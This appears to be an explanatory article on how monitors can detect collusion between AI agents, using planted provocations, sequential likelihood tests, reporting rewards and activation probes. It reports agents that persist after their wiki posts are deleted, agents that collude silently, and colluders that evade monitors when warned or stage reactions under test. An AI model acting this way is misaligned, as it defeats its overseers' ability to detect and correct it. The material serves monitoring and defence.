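Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing incidents. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers soon found at least 12 more sites that agents had reached. The researchers think the agents on these sites were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. When Axios published its article on 10 September, nobody had traced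 most of the new sites to a particular company, and OpenAI had acknowledged none of them.

According to Willison, the reaction on the wiki came from a human moderator, who noticed the posts and cleaned them up on 2 June. The site had been largely dormant, so a burst of new edits stood out. Deleting the posts didn't stop the agents, which made backup copies in case their posts were deleted again. They made about 13,000 more edits from 16 June onward.

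## Tests that a monitor can run

A missing reaction is harder to notice than a burst of edits on a dormant wiki. A monitor that relies on naturally occurring cases often can't tell what the agent saw or how often such an agent would react. A planted test removes some of this uncertainty because the monitor chooses the provocation and knows when the agent encountered it.

### Setting up the test

Before a test, the monitor should write down what will count as a reaction, where to look for it, and how long to wait. For a reviewer, this might be "rejects the file, or names the fault in any message or report, before the end of the session". The monitor should also write down how colluders would react. For example, a cartel that relies on punishment would respond to a price cut, so a missing response is evidence against that kind of cartel.

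A written rule prevents the monitor from adjusting the standard to fit the result. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman committed in advance to counting a finding as replicated only if a score fell to 0.75 or below. With two further models it fell to 0.774 and 0.797, so they reported only partial replication. If they had chosen the cut-off afterwards, 0.80 would have looked just as reasonable.

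The result also depends on where the monitor looks for reactions. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes a group of 100 AI agents working on mathematical proofs. Some complained about fraudulent proofs, but nobody was reading the complaint channel.

Next, the monitor gives the same provocation to agents that have never worked together and measures how often they react. These agents need the same model, instructions and history of feedback as the suspects. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) shows how much one sentence in the instructions can change the reaction rate. It tested auditing agents under pressure to change an estimate. When their superior also hinted at a promotion, the rate at which the agents escalated the matter rose by 71 percentage points in one model family but did not rise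 in another. When the client's finance chief hinted at a job, the rate rose by 97 and 63 points, respectively.

Further training can change the rate just as quickly. In the training run by Zarov and colleagues, the share of engineers that reported a falsified safety report rose from 36–38% to 68% within 25 training steps. That change raises the highest possible likelihood ratio for one silence, which occurs when colluders never report, from about 1.6 to 3.1. The monitor therefore has to remeasure the rate after each update.

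The measurement also needs enough trials. With 100 provocations, a measured reaction rate of 60% could easily be off by ten percentage points. If colluders react 10% of the time, six silences in a row favor collusion by a likelihood ratio of 130 when the expected reaction rate is 60%, but only 34 when it is 50%.

The colluders' reaction rate is harder to measure. A monitor can tell some agents to collude and then test them, but agents that start colluding on their own may behave differently. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, developed detectors on instructed collusion and found that they worked only partly on collusion that arose without instructions. It is safer to try several plausible rates and see whether the conclusion changes than to rely on a single estimate.

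Only then does the monitor plant provocations among the suspects' ordinary work and count the silences.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the suspected pair stays silent, the monitor changes one factor and tests again. It should save the pair's history and resume from the same point each time, as Cahyono did, so that it compares the same pair with and without the change.

The table covers three such changes. The monitor can replace the partner with a stranger, wipe both agents' memories, or reverse the provocation, so that the agent that stayed silent now commits the fault and its partner can object.

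| Explanation for the silence | A stranger replaces the partner | Both agents lose their memory | The provocation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity | Silence continues | Silence continues | The partner reacts at its own usual rate |
| Shared training | Silence continues | Silence continues | The partner is silent too, if it runs on the same model |
| Tacit convention | Reactions return, unless silence has become a general habit | Reactions return, at least for a while | The partner is silent too |
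| Explicit agreement | Reactions return, unless silence has become a general habit | Reactions return, unless a record of the agreement survives elsewhere | The partner is silent too, or returns the favour |

*Typical predictions. The first two changes concern the agent that stayed silent.*

Wiping the memory gives the clearest result. If reactions return, as they did in Cahyono's experiment, the agents could have objected all along, and something in their history had stopped them. Replacing the partner is less conclusive, because the remaining agent may keep its habit and the newcomer may pick it up. When Cahyono brought in a newcomer from a different model and left the reward in place, the new pair was accepting each other's unverified work again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. The first responses after a swap are therefore the most informative.

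Repeating the test with the agents' roles swapped helps to distinguish one passive agent from a weakness both agents share. In den Boer and colleagues' example with two prices, this would also have shown that only one seller ever responded to a price cut.

None of these changes reliably distinguishes a tacit convention from an explicit agreement. To tell them apart, the monitor needs the agents' messages, and even those may not mention the coordination. In one of the environments that Rose and colleagues examined, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

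### When to stop counting

Even an independent pair will sometimes be silent several times in a row, so a monitor that keeps testing until a result looks suspicious will eventually accuse an innocent pair. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Rose and colleagues recommend as a starting point for watching agents over time. The monitor updates the likelihood ratio after each provocation and stops as soon as the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit.

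It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. With reaction rates of 60% for independent agents and 10% for colluders, the steps are

silence: ln(0.9/0.4) = +0.81

reaction: ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79

The limits depend on the errors the monitor will tolerate. Let α be the chance of a false alarm about an independent pair, here 1%, and β the chance of clearing a colluding pair, here 10%. Then

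alarm at ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(90) = 4.50

clearance at ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.101) = −2.29

The monitor raises an alarm after six silences in a row, which bring the total to 4.87, and clears the pair after two reactions in a row, which bring it to −3.58. If the pair reacts once along the way, the monitor needs eight silences in total to raise the alarm.

The monitor can check the total after every provocation because an independent pair's likelihood ratio isn't expected to grow. Each provocation multiplies the ratio by 2.25 with probability 0.4 and by one sixth with probability 0.6, so the average multiplier is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Wald's limit of 90 is a slightly looser approximation. In this example, adding up the probabilities of the possible sequences gives a false-alarm rate of about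 0.8% and a miss rate of about 4%, both below the tolerated rates.

On average, the test needs about four provocations for an independent pair and eight for a colluding one. A test with a fixed number of provocations would need 11 to keep both error rates within the limits.

Passive agents that react 10% of the time will set off the alarm as often as colluders do.

### Twenty copies of one witness

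The calculation treats each silence as separate evidence. Suppose instead that twenty copies of one model see the same fault and none objects. If their silences have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula gives the number of independent witnesses they are worth:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

Adding more copies hardly helps, because at this correlation the result never reaches 2.

Statisticians use this formula for averages, so it only approximates the strength of the evidence. For an exact calculation in a simple case, suppose that half the time all twenty copies make the same choice together, and the rest of the time each chooses separately. At reaction rates of 60% and 10%, twenty silences then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. A monitor that multiplied the twenty individual ratios would get about 11 million.

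A monitor can estimate how correlated the misses are by giving the same set of faults to many unconnected copies and checking whether they miss the same ones. Using different kinds of faults, and witnesses that run on different models, should reduce the correlation. The same precaution applies to the sequential test, where six silences about one kind of fault may be much weaker evidence than six independent silences.

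### Nine true alarms and a hundred false ones

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 pairs of agents collude. A test that detects 90% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the others will catch about nine colluding pairs and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

Passive pairs greatly increase the number of false alarms. If 1,000 of the honest pairs are passive and the test flags 90% of them, the total rises to about 990, and fewer than 1% of all alarms are true.

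The monitor can test the flagged pairs again with new provocations. In the example without passive pairs, a second round would leave about eight true alarms and one false one, if the first round's false alarms were due to chance. Passive pairs would fail again, so the second round should also include something that passive agents and colluders react to differently, such as an outsider's faulty work.

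Some detectors are too indiscriminate to be worth repeating. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour in games of blackjack, some of them with secret signalling between players. The model marked every game as collusion, so its likelihood ratio was 1, meaning that a game was equally likely to be marked with or without signalling.

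### Giving agents a reason to report

An agent's silence is more informative if the agent had a good reason to speak. Naming one agent as safety lead gives that agent a reason, and a reward for reporting can give every agent one. If a reward raised the share of independent witnesses that report a violation from 6% to 90%, the highest possible likelihood ratio for silence would rise from 1.06 to 10.

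Competition authorities already reward reports by waiving penalties for the first cartel member to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of the European trucks cartel, which the manufacturer MAN revealed, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion. Chassang and Ortner explain that a member gains nothing by providing evidence without such leniency. Leniency gives a member that fears the others will confess a strong reason to confess first.

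In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar scheme for AI agents. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives the deposits of the others involved, but it must first put up a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Cryptography hides the reporter's identity.

Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations with ten agents, and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised the share of DeepSeek agents that colluded from 63% to 85%, which they attribute to fear of retaliation. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised the share of GPT agents that colluded from 53% to 67%. When agents had no deposit to lose, all of them colluded.

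An honest witness may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation, so silence is weaker evidence where reporters aren't anonymous. Rewards also tempt colluders to report. If half of them report, the ratio for silence in the earlier example falls from 10 to 5, but the monitor gains confessions, which are better evidence than silence. False reports are a more serious risk. They lost money in the simulations because the system manager could check a report by watching whether the accused agents behaved as described, but many real accusations would be harder to check.

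An operator's training can also discourage agents from reporting. If a team earns a shared reward for finished tasks, a report that stops an unsafe task reduces every member's reward, so the agents may learn to stay silent without agreeing to do so. Casheekar and Tangirala show that auditing agents at random and fining those that kept quiet can fail to fix this, even when the fines make reporting the better policy.

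In their model, each unsafe task has k witnesses, and any one of them can stop it. Let B be the team's total reward for completing the tasks and D the total expected fine if everyone is silent. If all the agents share one policy and each stays silent with probability p, the team can expect

B × pᵏ − D × p

With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, universal silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0, but training moves in small steps and can get stuck at silence. At full silence, a small reduction in p cuts the first term four times as fast as p itself, because any of the four witnesses might now stop the task. The team loses 4 units of reward for every 1.5 it saves in fines, so training pushes it back toward silence. This happens whenever p starts above (1.5/4)^(1/3), or about 0.72.

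In experiments with small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent, none of 48 teams whose members shared one network learned to report unsafe tasks reliably while still completing legitimate ones. When the witnesses of each task had separate networks, 9 of 48 teams did. So if agents stay silent after a monitor introduces fines, the monitor can't conclude that they have agreed to do so. Giving witnesses separately trained policies should make reporting easier to learn, and may also make their silences less correlated.

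### Comparing actions with the best joint plan

In some tasks, a monitor can calculate what the agents should have done without measuring what other agents do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language-model agents that scheduled meetings, divided up software work or arranged hospital transfers. Each task has a formula that scores every combination of the agents' choices. A team's *regret* is the gap between its score and the best possible score, called the cooperative optimum.

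An agent's regret is the most it could have earned, given what the others did, minus what it earned. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. Suppose each of five agents could have earned 10. If the two suspects earned 9 each and the three outsiders earned 6 each, their average regrets are 1 and 4, so the coalition advantage is 3.

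Nakamura and colleagues tested for collusion by giving two agents a private channel and comparing the agents' team with one that had only a public channel. A separate language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. They repeated this with 19 models.

When the two agents were instructed to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the message score also rose by at least one point for 15. Without such instructions, the advantage rose for 11 models, but the message score rose by at least one point for only two. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as mostly hidden collusion, which shows in the agents' actions but not in their messages.

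The evidence for that reading is weak. If a private channel made no difference, and the advantage was as likely to rise as to fall, it would rise for 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time, and for 15 or more about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that a private channel gives two agents extra room to communicate, so the agents may have planned better.

Agents also often showed the opposite pattern, "collusion on paper", in which they planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions. They may have coordinated badly, or the actions they wanted may not have been possible. Across the models, the message scores were weakly and negatively correlated with the coalition advantage (−0.14 and −0.24). A monitor that read only the messages would have accused some agents whose plans had no effect and missed others that had gained at the team's expense.

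The method needs a task with an explicit objective, and the monitor has to know which agents to treat as the coalition. The method also covers only single decisions, so it can't yet measure a favour that an agent returns weeks later.

### Detectors that read the instruction

Other monitors use a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on examples to distinguish the activations of colluders from those of other agents. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman showed that published probes, which had looked almost perfect, often detected the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so.

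In most of Mohsin and Rahman's simulations, a committee of three to eight agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had a secret instruction to push the worse option. In earlier tests, every agent with such an instruction counted as a colluder, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction along with a note that they had decided not to follow it.

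A reconstruction of one published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 19% of ordinary agents, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. But it also flagged 85% of the agents that refused, so the ratio was only about 1.04 for the question that matters, which is whether an agent that received the instruction chose to follow it.

Their own best probe scored colluders higher than refusers almost every time. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe scored a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

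A probe can detect the decision to collude to some extent. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same invitation and chosen freely whether to join. Without the instruction, it ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among the company's 10,000 pairs, a detector with those rates would find four or five of the ten colluding pairs and raise about 100 false alarms.

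They propose several controls for anyone who evaluates a collusion detector.

| Control | What happened when they applied it |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the outcome is known | A rule that only looked for votes for the worse option was nearly perfect after the vote and useless before it |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | The published detectors could barely tell them from colluders |
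| Remove the instruction and test again | The best probe lost most of its accuracy |
| Compare agents that chose differently under the same instruction | The best probe still gave many refusers high scores |
| Try a baseline that uses only features such as message length and speaking order | It ranked colluders above ordinary agents 88% of the time |
| Work out how much the public messages could reveal | In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote |
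| Recheck the alarm threshold on new tasks | A threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% or 4.0% on another task |

*Results reported by Mohsin and Rahman.*

A probe that detects an instruction can still be useful when the monitor can't see the instruction, for example after someone has tampered with an agent. The probes also detected agents whose goal of colluding came from training rather than from an instruction. But the probe did no better than chance on recordings of the mutual-review game, where nobody had told the agents to collude. A simple classifier based on word counts did well on those recordings because the agents had discussed the arrangement openly.

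Planted tests can use the same kind of control. If the monitor plants an invitation to collude, agents that read it and declined are a better comparison group than agents that never received it.

### Agents that know about the test

Agents that recognise a test may stage the expected reactions, which makes a pass weaker evidence of honesty. Volkswagen's software did something similar in the emissions scandal that Chassang and Ortner cite, keeping cars' emissions low under test conditions but not in normal use. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, warning colluders about a monitor reduced the share of collusion attempts the monitor caught from 87% to 71%. The share fell to 55% when the colluders were also told to avoid detection, although resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss.

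Some coordination also appears only when the monitor compares several agents, and the monitor usually doesn't know which ones to compare. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. A monitor that checks every group will find some that look suspicious by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold. Rose and colleagues tried several ways of combining agents' scores and found that none was best for every model and task.

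### What planted tests cost

A planted fault can do real damage if every reviewer approves it, so the monitor should plant it in a copy of the work or have something outside the agents' control stop it before release. A planted price cut is harder to contain, because real customers pay the lower price and independent rivals may match it.

Tests can also change the agents. A reviewer that receives feedback on planted faults learns from them, so the expected reaction rate measured beforehand may no longer apply. This change may be welcome if the reviewer becomes more careful, but the monitor then has to measure the rate again.

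Testing 10,000 mostly independent pairs takes about 42,000 provocations, or about four per pair, while a fixed test of 11 per pair would take 110,000. A monitor that can't run that many could start with the agents that could do the most harm. In Nakamura and colleagues' hospital task, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared resources.

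### What an alarm justifies

Courts require different odds of guilt for different penalties. Chassang and Ortner put the usual American standard for civil cases at roughly even odds, a stricter one for serious civil cases at about 2 to 1, and the criminal standard at about 10 to 1. In the example of 10,000 pairs without passive agents, one alarm gives odds of 9 to 100. A second, independent alarm raises them to about 8 to 1, which would satisfy both civil standards but not the criminal one.

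An operator can act on weaker evidence when the action is cheap and easy to undo. A step is worth taking if the probability of collusion, multiplied by the loss the step would prevent, exceeds the step's cost. If undetected collusion by one pair would cost €50,000 and the probability after one alarm is about 8%, a step that would prevent the whole loss is worth up to about €4,000. A €500 search of the pair's messages is sensible, but retraining both agents for €10,000 isn't. After the second alarm, the probability is about 89%, and retraining is worth the money if it would prevent the loss.

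Between a search and a replacement, the operator can send some of the pair's work to an independent reviewer, or check whether the agents have the information they need to object. These steps help even if the pair is only passive. Chassang and Ortner also favour frequent, moderate responses over rare, severe ones, partly because small penalties need less proof and quick feedback is easier to learn from.

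Chassang and Ortner suggest a safeguard for pricing agents that doesn't require accusing anyone. It is a *wrapper*, a second program between the pricing agent and the market. The wrapper follows the agent's recommended price as long as that price earns well, and switches when, judging by past results, another price would have earned more in the short run. If every seller uses one, threats of future punishment eventually stop working, because no seller keeps passing up a profitable price cut. This is guaranteed only over a very large number of periods, and they don't yet know whether it would happen quickly enough in a real market. The wrapper could also hinder honest sellers with good reasons to give up profit today, such as a new firm that prices low to build up its business.
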